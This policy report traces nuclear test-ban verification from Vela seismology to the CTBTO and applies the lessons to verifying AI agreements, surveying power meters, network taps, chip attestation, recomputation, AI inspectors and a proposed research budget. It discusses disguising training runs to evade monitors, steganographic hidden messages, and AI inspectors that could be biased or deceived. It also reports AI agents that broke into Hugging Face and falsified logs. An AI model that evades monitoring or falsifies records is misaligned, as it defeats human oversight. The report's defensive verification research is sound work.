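The US Coast and Geodetic Survey used Vela money to set up the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which had about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. All of them recorded continuously in the same format. Before that, seismological institutions had mostly kept their own paper records, which outsiders rarely saw. With the network, researchers could compare recordings of the same explosion from around the world. Geologists also used it to develop the theory of plate tectonics.

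ARPA also paid for seismic arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over an area. Analysts combine their signals so that random noise partly cancels out. The first of a set of small arrays, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, appeared able to detect events of magnitude 4 from more than 2,000 miles away. Much larger arrays followed in Montana and Norway. Other researchers found that a seismometer in a deep borehole picked up signals five to ten times more clearly against the background noise.

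Better data also indicated that there were fewer Soviet earthquakes to distinguish from nuclear tests than American officials had thought. Using earthquake records from 1932 and 1936, they had estimated that the Soviet Union had 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75. Newer records reduced the estimate to about 40.

To test decoupling, ARPA planned to dig a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, which was supposed to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started digging. The stalled experiment was still informative, because a government trying to cheat this way would have faced the same difficulties while also having to keep the work secret.

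The first pair of Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963. The ARPA history concludes that satellite detection was simple and cheap, and counts it among Vela's great successes. This surprised the officials who had approved the satellites. Herbert York, the Defense Department's head of research, had argued that a space system would be complicated and expensive, and he thought it nonsense to worry about Soviet tests behind the moon.

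### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Seismologists eventually found that comparing two kinds of wave distinguished explosions from earthquakes much better than the direction of the first jolt did. Body waves travel through the Earth's deep interior, while surface waves spread around the outside and vibrate much more slowly. Each has its own magnitude scale, mb for body waves and Ms for surface waves. An explosion is a sudden push from a small space, whereas an earthquake involves slower movement along a longer fault. So if the two produce equally strong body waves, the earthquake normally produces much stronger surface waves.

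An American underground explosion in the Aleutian Islands, for example, had an Ms of only 3.9. Researchers would have expected an earthquake with the same mb to have an Ms of about 6.1. Each whole step on these scales means waves ten times larger, so a difference of 2.2 means surface waves about 160 times larger (10^2.2). The gap is usually smaller. In Nevada it averaged 0.8, so an earthquake with the same mb would produce surface waves about six times larger than an explosion's.

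This method came too late for the negotiators, because one of the first careful studies of it appeared only in 1963. Until then, they had relied almost entirely on the first body waves to arrive. Later work showed that analysts could identify 90% of events with an mb of 4.5 or more as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be explosions, and could sort the rest by comparing mb with Ms. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had wanted in 1963.

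### Three inspections or seven

In 1961 the United States asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* of March 1962 records that American officials did not yet trust distant instruments to replace international controls. But the United States lowered its demand as Vela researchers found fewer earthquakes that could hide a test. After the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections and Khrushchev offered two or three. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three. The two sides also disagreed over whether to place seven or three automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, so accounts of the dispute are easy to confuse.

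Vela data suggested that 10 to 15 events of magnitude 4.75 or more would remain unidentified in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose that 12 of these are earthquakes, that inspectors choose sites at random, and that they always recognise a test site they visit. If the Soviet Union adds one secret test, three inspections would have a 3/13, or 23%, chance of finding it, and seven would have a 54% chance. If a 40% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, as in the report's earlier example, three inspections would be too few to deter the test, but seven would be enough.

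A single test may be of little use to a weapons programme, however. If the Soviet Union carried out four secret tests, three inspections would have a 61% chance of finding at least one, and seven would have a 93% chance. Whether three were enough therefore depended on what kind of cheating the United States feared. Mark Daley points out in War on the Rocks that the figures of three and seven reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and did not come from technical experts.

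The assumption that inspectors would find the right place was also doubtful. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome in New Mexico, about 350 metres underground. Seismic readings put it about 130 kilometres deep, which alone would have led analysts to classify it as an earthquake. The readings also misplaced it so badly that the real site lay outside the 200 square kilometres that a Soviet proposal would have opened to inspectors.

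Soviet leaders saw inspections as a cover for spying, and many in the US Congress opposed a ban with so few inspections. In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a treaty that did not ban underground tests, and negotiators finished one in ten days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, has no verification provisions because both sides expected to detect violations with national technical means. Underground tests stayed legal because monitoring them seemed to require inspections the two governments could not agree on.

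The American military also wanted to keep testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on a large underground programme and on better monitoring, which was another reason to continue Vela. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Rehearsals for a treaty

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data, although a complete ban still seemed distant. The group organised three international trials. In the first, in 1984, participants exchanged measurements taken from their recordings, such as wave arrival times. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged the recordings themselves. The third began in 1995 and ran continuously, with a prototype data centre near Washington. According to the National Research Council, that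 centre grew out of an ARPA-funded computing facility, and developing it took most of ARPA's remaining budget for the field from 1991.

Scientists from the two superpowers also had to learn to trust each other's measurements. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Such a dispute could arise because the test sites differed in geology. Under the formulas that Richards and Zavales cite, a legal 150-kiloton explosion at the main Soviet site would have a magnitude of about 6.1, but an analyst who applied the Nevada formula would calculate a yield of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. American analysts adjusted for the difference in geology but disagreed about how much to adjust.

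In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out the Joint Verification Experiment. Each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site with instruments placed close to the device. Both sides could then compare the directly measured yield with the seismic signal recorded far away. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, entered into force in 1990 with new verification rules.

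Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in January 1994, and the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The treaty's seismic network has 170 stations, about as many as the experts proposed in 1958, and can locate events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America.

### A monitoring system without a treaty in force

A preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO after the organisation it is meant to become, has been building the network since 1997. Besides seismic stations, the network uses underwater microphones, sensors for very low-frequency sound in the air, and detectors for radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 321 planned stations, of which 293 were certified and 13 had not been started at the end of 2025. The commission's inspectors hold exercises, but they cannot inspect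 a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force.

The network registered all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. By most estimates the first had a yield of less than one kiloton, well below the five kilotons that the Geneva experts had hoped to identify. Its seismic waves indicated an explosion but could not show that it was nuclear. About two weeks after that test, a station in Yellowknife, Canada, detected radioactive xenon that analysts traced to North Korea.

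The system costs roughly $130 million a year to run, paid mainly by the 187 countries that have signed the treaty. In late 2025 they froze the budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. The CTBTO warns that it cannot keep running equipment that has outlived its useful life. The EU has voluntarily contributed more than €36 million since 2006, and in a 2026 statement it asked the organisation how it would deal with its financial situation. Research funding has also been vulnerable. The United States planned $8.8 million for outside research on monitoring in 1997, the year after the treaty opened for signature, down from about $12 million in each of the previous two years.

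The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only when all 44 countries named in an annex have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. North Korea has never signed.

### Whether research or politics decided the outcome

There is good evidence that research made agreement possible. The 1963 treaty banned the tests that governments could monitor from a distance and left out the ones they thought they could not. The United States demanded fewer inspections as the data improved. When negotiators returned to a complete ban in 1994, they had a working prototype of a monitoring system to build on and reached agreement in less than three years, whereas the talks from 1958 to 1963 had failed to produce a complete ban.

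The dates suggest that politics was a bigger obstacle to a complete ban than poor detection. In the late 1960s, seismologists reached the standard that the United States had set, but the ban took almost another 30 years and the end of the Cold War. Much of the opposition in 1963 came from people who wanted to keep developing weapons, and better seismographs would not have changed their minds. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 even though monitoring was far better by then.

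Politics therefore seems to have determined when governments would agree, while research widened the range of agreements they could consider. Research did more than remove an excuse, because doubts about cheating can block a treaty if they persuade a third of the Senate. Research also created new doubts. The Hardtack II data and the decoupling theory gave opponents of a ban stronger arguments, and it took years of further work to show that the dangers were smaller than they had seemed.

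Vela survived the long wait partly because it had other uses. The United States wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing whether or not a treaty existed, and seismologists wanted the data for their research. The Institute for Progress recommends that DARPA set up a research programme on AI verification. If an AI agreement takes as long as the test ban did, such a programme would probably also need users who want its results even without a treaty.

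## What AI verification research would develop

AI verification researchers need to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work without relying on the operator's word, much as seismologists had to learn to tell a nuclear explosion from an earthquake by its effects at a distance. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed monitoring compute to check compliance with rules on large training runs, and researchers have since begun to test the tools this would need.

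Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Do the operator's records match what the chips did? Do the recorded models, data and code satisfy the rules? Did the known data centres run anything missing from the records? Does anyone have a data centre that inspectors don't know about? Most instruments can answer only one or two of these questions, and they differ in which information they keep secret.

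| Method | What it measures | What the inspector learns | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Current or power on a supply cable | Whether chips are probably training, and very roughly how much they compute | Models, data and code |
| Network tap | Data moving between chips, or in and out of a site | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The content, if only sealed machines analyse it |
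| Attestation | Programs and data, recorded and signed by the chip | Which program produced which result | The content, if the chip's protections hold |
| Recomputation | A sample of declared work, run again | Whether the sampled records are true | The content, if both sides guard the facility that re-runs it |
| AI inspector | Code, logs and documents | A yes or no | Everything else, if the inspector's memory is really wiped |
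| National technical means | Buildings, heat, signals and chip sales | Where large computing sites may be | Most of what happens inside |

### Measuring current and power

Training follows a regular cycle that inference lacks. In each cycle, the chips process a batch of data, work out corrections to the model's weights and then apply them. Applying the corrections keeps a chip's memory busy but not its arithmetic units, so its power draw briefly dips. In a large run, thousands of chips exchange corrections at the same moment, which makes the whole site's power draw rise and fall about once a second. A meter on the supply cable can record this pattern without reading any of the data on the chips.

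In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200, a high-end AI chip hosted by Amodo Design. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of computing unrelated to AI. A statistical classifier sorted recordings of models that were not in its training data into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy.

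They also disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from only the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that flags the dip in power raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would hold back even a developer who escaped detection.

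AI chips already report their power use and temperature. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to classify work on nine chip models with 98.2% accuracy, though detection fell to 43% against the disguise that was hardest to detect. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could forge them. Inspectors could avoid this problem by using their own probe, but they would need access to the building and would probably have to guard the probe continuously.

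A classifier trained on known ways of disguising a workload may miss a new one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore trained a monitor only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. He recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small language model, and hid short bursts of training among periods of declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

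One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if it were typical, 10,000 chips with a monitor each would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would then need a way to combine the signals before acting on them. The monitor also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If inspectors leave out something the operator normally does, the monitor raises constant alarms, so they can see that something is wrong. But if the operator contaminates the recording with training, the monitor may raise no alarm when hidden training takes place. Inspectors can test for contamination by running some training themselves to see whether the monitor reacts, but Kimpson found that this test does not expose every kind.

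Inspectors are unlikely to get a probe on every chip. It is more realistic to meter the power supply to a rack of chips or a whole building, where the signals of many machines mix. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated what such a meter would record. The rhythm of training drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip and chips slow down when they overheat. The researchers tracked this rhythm with a method that sonar operators use to follow a tone whose frequency drifts.

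With at least two power readings a second, the researchers' method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording. An inspector who acted separately on each of the day's 288 recordings would get about three false alarms daily. By combining a day's recordings, the researchers cut the rate to 0.1% per day, or about one false alarm in 1,000 days, and still caught at least 87% of runs that used the strongest disguise they found. In small-scale tests, that disguise raised the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. But all the power data were simulated, and other equipment with a similar cycle could also set off the alarm.

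### Why power use is a poor measure of quantity

A meter is much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy needed for one operation depends on the data, the number format and the voltage, none of which the inspector can see from outside. Suppose an honest operator might use 1.0 to 1.4 units of energy per operation. If the operator declares 100 operations, the inspector has to accept any reading up to 140 units. If the declared work used only 100 units, the other 40 could power 40 hidden operations at 1.0 unit each. Hidden work must also fit into the chips' free time, so the limit depends on whether the spare energy or the spare time runs out first.

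Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest set of extra assumptions, which included that inspectors could re-run the declared work while observing how the chips operated.

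In the report's earlier example of a site with 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days, 41% would be about 8.9 million hidden chip-hours, more than enough for a forbidden run of 5 million. With a limit of 5.9%, only about 1.3 million could be hidden. Power meters are therefore promising for recognising the kind of work, but they would have to be combined with other methods to check limits on its quantity.

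The declarations can also mislead even when nobody cheats. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An operator might declare a run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, and an inspector who didn't know about the repetition could mistake the difference for a hidden run.

### Tapping the network

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, because trusted computers could check the intermediate results that chips exchange against what the declared program should produce. But tapping all of this traffic would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced connection hardware, part of which sits in the same package as the chip. The operator would also have to leave the data unencrypted or share the keys with inspectors, which could make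 the data easier to steal.

It is easier to tap the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this without a processor that both governments must trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed it for data centres that answer customers' requests and entered it in a research competition, so it is still far from a treaty instrument. A separate trusted facility would have to check whether the recorded requests produce the recorded answers, and inspectors would have to search the site for secret transmitters.

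Even with a complete copy of the traffic, inspectors might miss a hidden message. An operator could use steganography, hiding the message in small, apparently random variations in a model's answers. To rule this out, inspectors need to know exactly what the answers should have been.

### Chips that certify their own work

Some security features in AI chips could support attestation, in which a chip certifies what it has done. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that the chip's basic software is an approved version. That software records which program and data the chip uses and signs the record with a secret key stored in the chip. An inspector who checks the signature learns that a genuine chip produced the record, and can ask for a test of the model without seeing the model.

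*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes signed records as receipts. A developer could present receipts for all the work in its data centres to show that none of it belonged to a forbidden training run and that the total accounts for the capacity of all the chips. A security processor could also confirm that some chips were idle. A complete set of receipts would therefore provide the information about the quantity of work that power meters miss.

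Attestation can give a more direct view of a chip's work than a meter or a tap, and chipmakers already offer some of the technology. NVIDIA, Huawei and Google have introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. The UK AI Security Institute has used such technology to run confidential safety tests, though in a pilot whose partners, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, wanted it to work.

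Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a hostile government. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's chip security technologies in 2024. Engineers can't fix some hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each because of a serious flaw would cost $120 billion. Putting the security functions in a separate device beside the chip makes them easier to inspect and replace, but that device must infer some of the chip's activity from outside.

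### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can test an operator's records by rerunning some of its jobs, without having to trust its chips. For each job, the operator stores a record with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the results. Inspectors then pick jobs at random, rerun them, and check the results against the stored fingerprints. Because the operator can't know in advance which jobs they will pick, it has to keep all its records accurate.

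Verification is difficult because two honest runs of the same computation can produce different results. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the software, the type of chip and the number of requests the chip processes together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input gave 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to choose the most likely next word each time.

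Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by measuring how far the operator's output differs from the inspectors' own. Language models normally pick each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random. If both sides use the same starting value for the random choices, over 98% of tokens match. The remaining mismatches usually occur where tokens were nearly tied, whereas a different model or setting produces larger deviations. From about 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly when an operator had substituted a cheaper, heavily compressed version of the model. It requires no extra computation from the operator, but tolerating small deviations leaves a little room for hidden variation.

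*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that inspectors can often remove the tolerance for rounding errors. If the operator records the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the work was divided and how many requests ran together, the rounding errors become predictable. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces them on ordinary processors, without AI chips. In one test on part of a small language model, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real chips. The method works for inference on NVIDIA hardware, except with some software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

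Training is harder to reproduce because it involves more calculations whose order can vary. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (April 2026) argues that nobody can re-run a training process and get exactly the same model, so a mismatch proves nothing. *OPEN-1B* (September 2026) describes a counterexample, a small language model for which anyone can reproduce each training step exactly, even on an ordinary laptop or desktop processor. Its developers also released the training data and copies of the model saved every 100 steps, so a checker can start from any of them. However, the main calculations run several times slower than with standard software.

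A frontier developer is very unlikely to accept such a slowdown in a run costing billions of dollars. *OVIG* (2026) proposes to check training less strictly by comparing the two runs' corrections to the model and allowing small, harmless differences. The slowdown from exact reproduction may also shrink. Cankaya notes that developers of the largest models already prefer software that adds numbers in a fixed order, because it makes their own training more stable and easier to reproduce.

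Zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the model, are still far too slow to replace recomputation. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a medium-sized model would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

Recomputing a declared job can confirm that it produces the declared result, but not that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues therefore combine recomputation with power meters, which provide the rough total needed for compute accounting. They add that inspectors would need further tests to catch an operator who fabricates a plausible record of training that never took place.

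### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can't re-run everything, but they don't need to. Suppose a share f of an operator's records is false, and re-running a false record always exposes it. A single random check misses the false records with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of records are false (f = 1%) and inspectors check 300 at random (k = 300), the chance of missing every false record is (0.99)^300, or about 5%, so the chance of detection is about 95%. The same 300 checks work nearly as well on ten million records as on a hundred thousand. For 95% confidence, inspectors need roughly 3/f checks, or about 3,000 when 0.1% of the records are false. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks would detect a 0.1% violation with 96% probability, and that tens to hundreds of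 ordinary processors could re-run enough work to give strong assurance.

Deterrence may require even fewer checks. If a 40% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable, as in the report's first deterrence example, 51 checks would be enough against an operator that falsifies 1% of its records. But if inspectors recognise a false record only half the time they check one, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − f/2)^k, and the chance of detection with 300 checks drops from 95% to 78%. Inspectors also have to select jobs with probability proportional to the computing each one used. Otherwise a large violation could be confined to a few records they are unlikely to choose.

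False mismatches create a bigger problem. Suppose that an honestly reported job fails to match 0.1% of the time because of rounding or an unrecorded software difference. Over 10,000 checks, an honest operator would have ten mismatches on average, and the chance of having none would be less than one in 20,000. If every mismatch counted as a violation, inspectors would almost certainly accuse a state that had kept the agreement.

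Inspectors could instead investigate only if they found more than 20 mismatches. If the mismatches are independent, an honest operator would exceed that number about once in 600 rounds of inspection. An operator that falsified 1% of its records would produce about 110 mismatches and almost certainly be caught. But one that falsified 0.1% would produce about 20 and escape more than half the time. Without false mismatches, 10,000 checks would catch that operator almost every time. Exact reproduction is therefore valuable even if it has drawbacks, because it lets inspectors treat a single mismatch as serious evidence.

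Rerunning a suspicious job would remove mismatches caused by chance, but not those with a lasting cause, such as an incorrectly recorded software version. Inspectors would have to work with the operator's engineers to find that cause before reporting a violation.

The formula applies only to a list of records, and f is the share of those records that are false. An undeclared data centre contributes no records to the list, so the chance of selecting one of its jobs is zero, however many checks inspectors make.

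### AI inspectors that answer yes or no

Checking compliance with some rules requires judgement as well as measurement. For example, an agreement might ban research on AI systems that improve themselves but allow ordinary product development. An inspector might have to read code and internal plans to tell the two apart, and a human inspector would remember what they had read. The Institute for Progress describes an alternative in which an AI system that both sides trust reads the secret material, gives the shortest answer necessary, and then has its memory wiped.

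A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but twenty of them can distinguish about a million possibilities (2^20). A government with free choice of questions could therefore use the inspector to extract secrets one bit at a time, so governments would have to agree in advance on the wording and number of the questions.

The short answer also makes mistakes hard to notice, because neither side would see the AI inspector's reasoning. The inspected government could plant material to mislead the inspector, the government that supplied the inspector could have trained it to favour one answer, or the inspector could misunderstand what it reads. Researchers could test candidate inspectors on mock data centres with planted violations. They should also test for deception, given that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 falsified logs. The Institute for Progress counts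 AI inspectors among four promising kinds of verification technology, alongside metering, chip mechanisms and spot checks, but considers none of them mature.

### Finding undeclared data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulation, each chip and its supporting equipment use about 1.1 kilowatts at full power. At that rate, 10,000 chips need about 11 megawatts. Almost all of that becomes heat, which infrared sensors on satellites might detect. But factories and ordinary data centres also produce heat, so intelligence agencies could use the images only to decide where to look, and would have to combine them with other evidence.

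Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly selected AI chips at every stage from factory to destruction. This sampling can help find hidden sites because it draws from a list of chips rather than a list of declared work. Suppose a country has registered 2 million chips and secretly diverted 1% of them, or 20,000, enough for two sites of 10,000 chips. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random from the register and ask to see each one, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the owner can't produce. If only 2,000 chips are missing, the chance is 26%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

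The list has to be complete for this to work. It would omit chips that left the factory before registration began or came from a factory the inspectors don't know about. Inspectors might trace many of the older chips afterwards, but some uncertainty would remain. Small devices are even harder. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile equipment such as weapons.

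People may report violations that instruments miss. Of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose, three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The other three are chip security, network taps and physical sensors such as power meters. If 500 people know about a secret data centre and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. With 50 people it is about 40%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and punish anyone who talked. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so they could start early, but nobody can say with much confidence how well they would work against a determined state.

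Chips could also be built to stop working unless they regularly receive a digital permission. A hidden data centre would then become useless even if nobody found it. But whoever issues the permissions could shut down a rival's AI industry, perhaps during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which the inspected state issues its own permissions while its rival monitors the number issued. This could reveal that undeclared chips exist without giving a foreign government the power to shut chips down.

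## What an AI verification research programme would cost and who pays now

Most of these instruments are still designs or small laboratory tests, and the Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on them. A looser definition gives a larger figure. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, and FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended. The two figures need not conflict, because much of what they discussed, such as confidential computing, also has uses unrelated to treaties.

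### Money for verifying agreements

The clearest figures come from private donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a $4.1 million funding round for security hardware that could prove to several governments how AI chips are being used, without exposing the work. The investor Jaan Tallinn provided $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The largest recommended grant, $1.2 million, was for Amodo Design, which later hosted the chip used in Gargiulo and Kulp's power measurements.

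In a second round in 2025, Longview Philanthropy expected to award $2 million to $10 million through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*. It wanted hardware that could help verify a treaty between the United States and China, but also hardware for enforcing American export controls, so only part of the money was for agreements. If Longview kept to its range, the two rounds totalled $6 million to $14 million. There are also smaller grants, such as one described in Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* for cryptographic proofs of how much computing a training run used.

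No reliable figure exists for what the American, Chinese and EU governments spend on verifying AI agreements. They may well spend something, since some of the work may be secret or part of a chip security budget. But the Institute for Progress recommends that DARPA and the National Science Foundation "set up" verification programmes, which suggests that it knew of no dedicated ones. It also says that no organisation is responsible for making sure verification tools are ready if governments suddenly need them.

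The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI. The Institute wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year for all its work. The website Granted AI reports that CAISI received $6 million in Senate appropriations, but this is a weak source, and a Senate figure may differ from the final budget. Jake Taylor, who set up the government's AI safety effort in 2023, writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that his team lacked the money and access to work inside the leading companies, and that the gap remains.

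### Larger sums for related research

Governments and companies spend much more on making AI systems safe and secure. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has nearly £50 million for *Scaling Trust*, a programme meant to help AI agents negotiate and trade securely on people's behalf. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and aims to use AI to verify critical systems, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI*. Britain's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for research on making AI systems behave as intended.

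Scaling Trust comes closest to verification research. Its teams will attack each other's systems in open competitions, and ARIA accepts proposals for tamper-resistant hardware. But the programme concerns agreements between AI agents, not governments. Adding the three British programmes to the two philanthropic rounds would make the known funding for verifying intergovernmental agreements look more than ten times larger than it is.

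Company money also goes mainly to general safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million from AI developers and philanthropists. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes another, with Google DeepMind as a partner, that offers up to $10 million for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting. In October 2026 NVIDIA promised British researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years to study the safety and security of AI agents.

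### From a list of targets to a working data centre

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress, proposes a programme to take verification tools from designs to a working data centre. CAISI and industry would lead an AI Verification Consortium, whose members would decide what to verify and by when, then give grants to technical teams and coordinate the later stages.

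Engineers need precise targets from the consortium, such as a 40% chance of detecting a secret training run of 5 million chip-hours, with at most one false alarm a year. "Detect secret training" is too vague to design for. If the consortium still had only broad aims after a year, a funder would have good reason to stop funding it.

The consortium would next arrange testbeds of AI hardware that researchers can tamper with and even break. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system over $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster tens of millions. The Institute hopes AI companies and cloud providers will donate much of the equipment.

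Companies do make donations on this scale. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* reports pledges of computing credits and software for a federal science programme in October 2026. However, a verification programme needs the machines themselves, because credits normally buy time on a machine in someone else's building, where a researcher cannot clamp a probe to the power cable or try to open a sealed case. The testbeds should produce prototypes and a record of how people defeated them. This stage would have failed if the prototypes worked only when the operator cooperated.

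Prizes suit problems for which the consortium can define success in advance. One precedent, ZPrize, paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speeds improved by a factor of 2.3 to 11.3, depending on the category, and the improvement reached 150-fold in one category. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving one 2,000-token answer takes 18 days. Even a 150-fold improvement would only cut that to about three hours.

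A prize can also go to a solution that is useless in practice. Undisguised training is easy to recognise from power readings, so a prize should reward only methods that still detect training when it is disguised. If nobody wins, the funder keeps the prize money but still has no verification tool.

The most ambitious stage is a competition between teams, which could include companies and national AI institutes. Judges would first look for weaknesses on paper, such as an employee a cheat could blackmail, because experiments might miss them. Each team that passed would get its own cluster drawing less than one megawatt, enough for up to about 900 chips at 1.1 kilowatts each. The teams would agree on mock treaties, such as one that allows only inference, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

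These rules test the kind of cheating that verification has the best chance of deterring. Longview Philanthropy thinks technical safeguards can deter a state that fears being caught, but probably cannot stop one that tampers openly.

The competition should measure both detection and false alarms. A system that detects only 40% of violations would catch four in a row less than 3% of the time (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026), so catching four out of four would be good evidence that a system does better than that. False alarms take longer to measure, because a team would need about 300 days of honest work without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the system raises them on fewer than 1% of such days. Both results apply only to the kinds of cheating and honest work that the teams tried, and the Institute warns that no mock competition can match the skill of a top intelligence service.

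The consortium would then combine the surviving methods in a pilot data centre that runs realistic AI work. It should not build the pilot while teams in the competition can still regularly cheat undetected. The Institute expects to need several attempts, with intelligence agencies trying to evade the checks each time. The pilot should produce a complete design that other operators can copy, along with its price and its effect on speed. The pilot would fail if it slowed work more than companies would tolerate, even if nobody could evade the checks.

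At the same time, DARPA would build complete prototypes, as it did for Vela, and the NSF would fund the underlying science. The NSF has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, independent research organisations that tackle technical problems too large for ordinary grants. A tenth of that would provide $15 million a year without a new vote in Congress. The Institute accepts some duplication because the work is urgent and nobody knows which approach will succeed.

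### An illustrative yearly budget

The Institute gives equipment prices but no total for the programme. The budget below combines those prices with assumed quantities and spreads the equipment cost over three years.

| Item | Assumption | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Prototyping clusters | Two at $30 million each | 20 |
| Competition clusters | Six teams, each with two $3 million racks | 12 |
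| Pilot data centre | $45 million | 15 |
| Research teams | 30 at $2 million a year each | 60 |
| Prizes | Slightly more than ZPrize paid in total | 5 |
| Staff, judges and attackers | 40 people at $0.46 million a year each | 18 |
| **Total** | | **130** |

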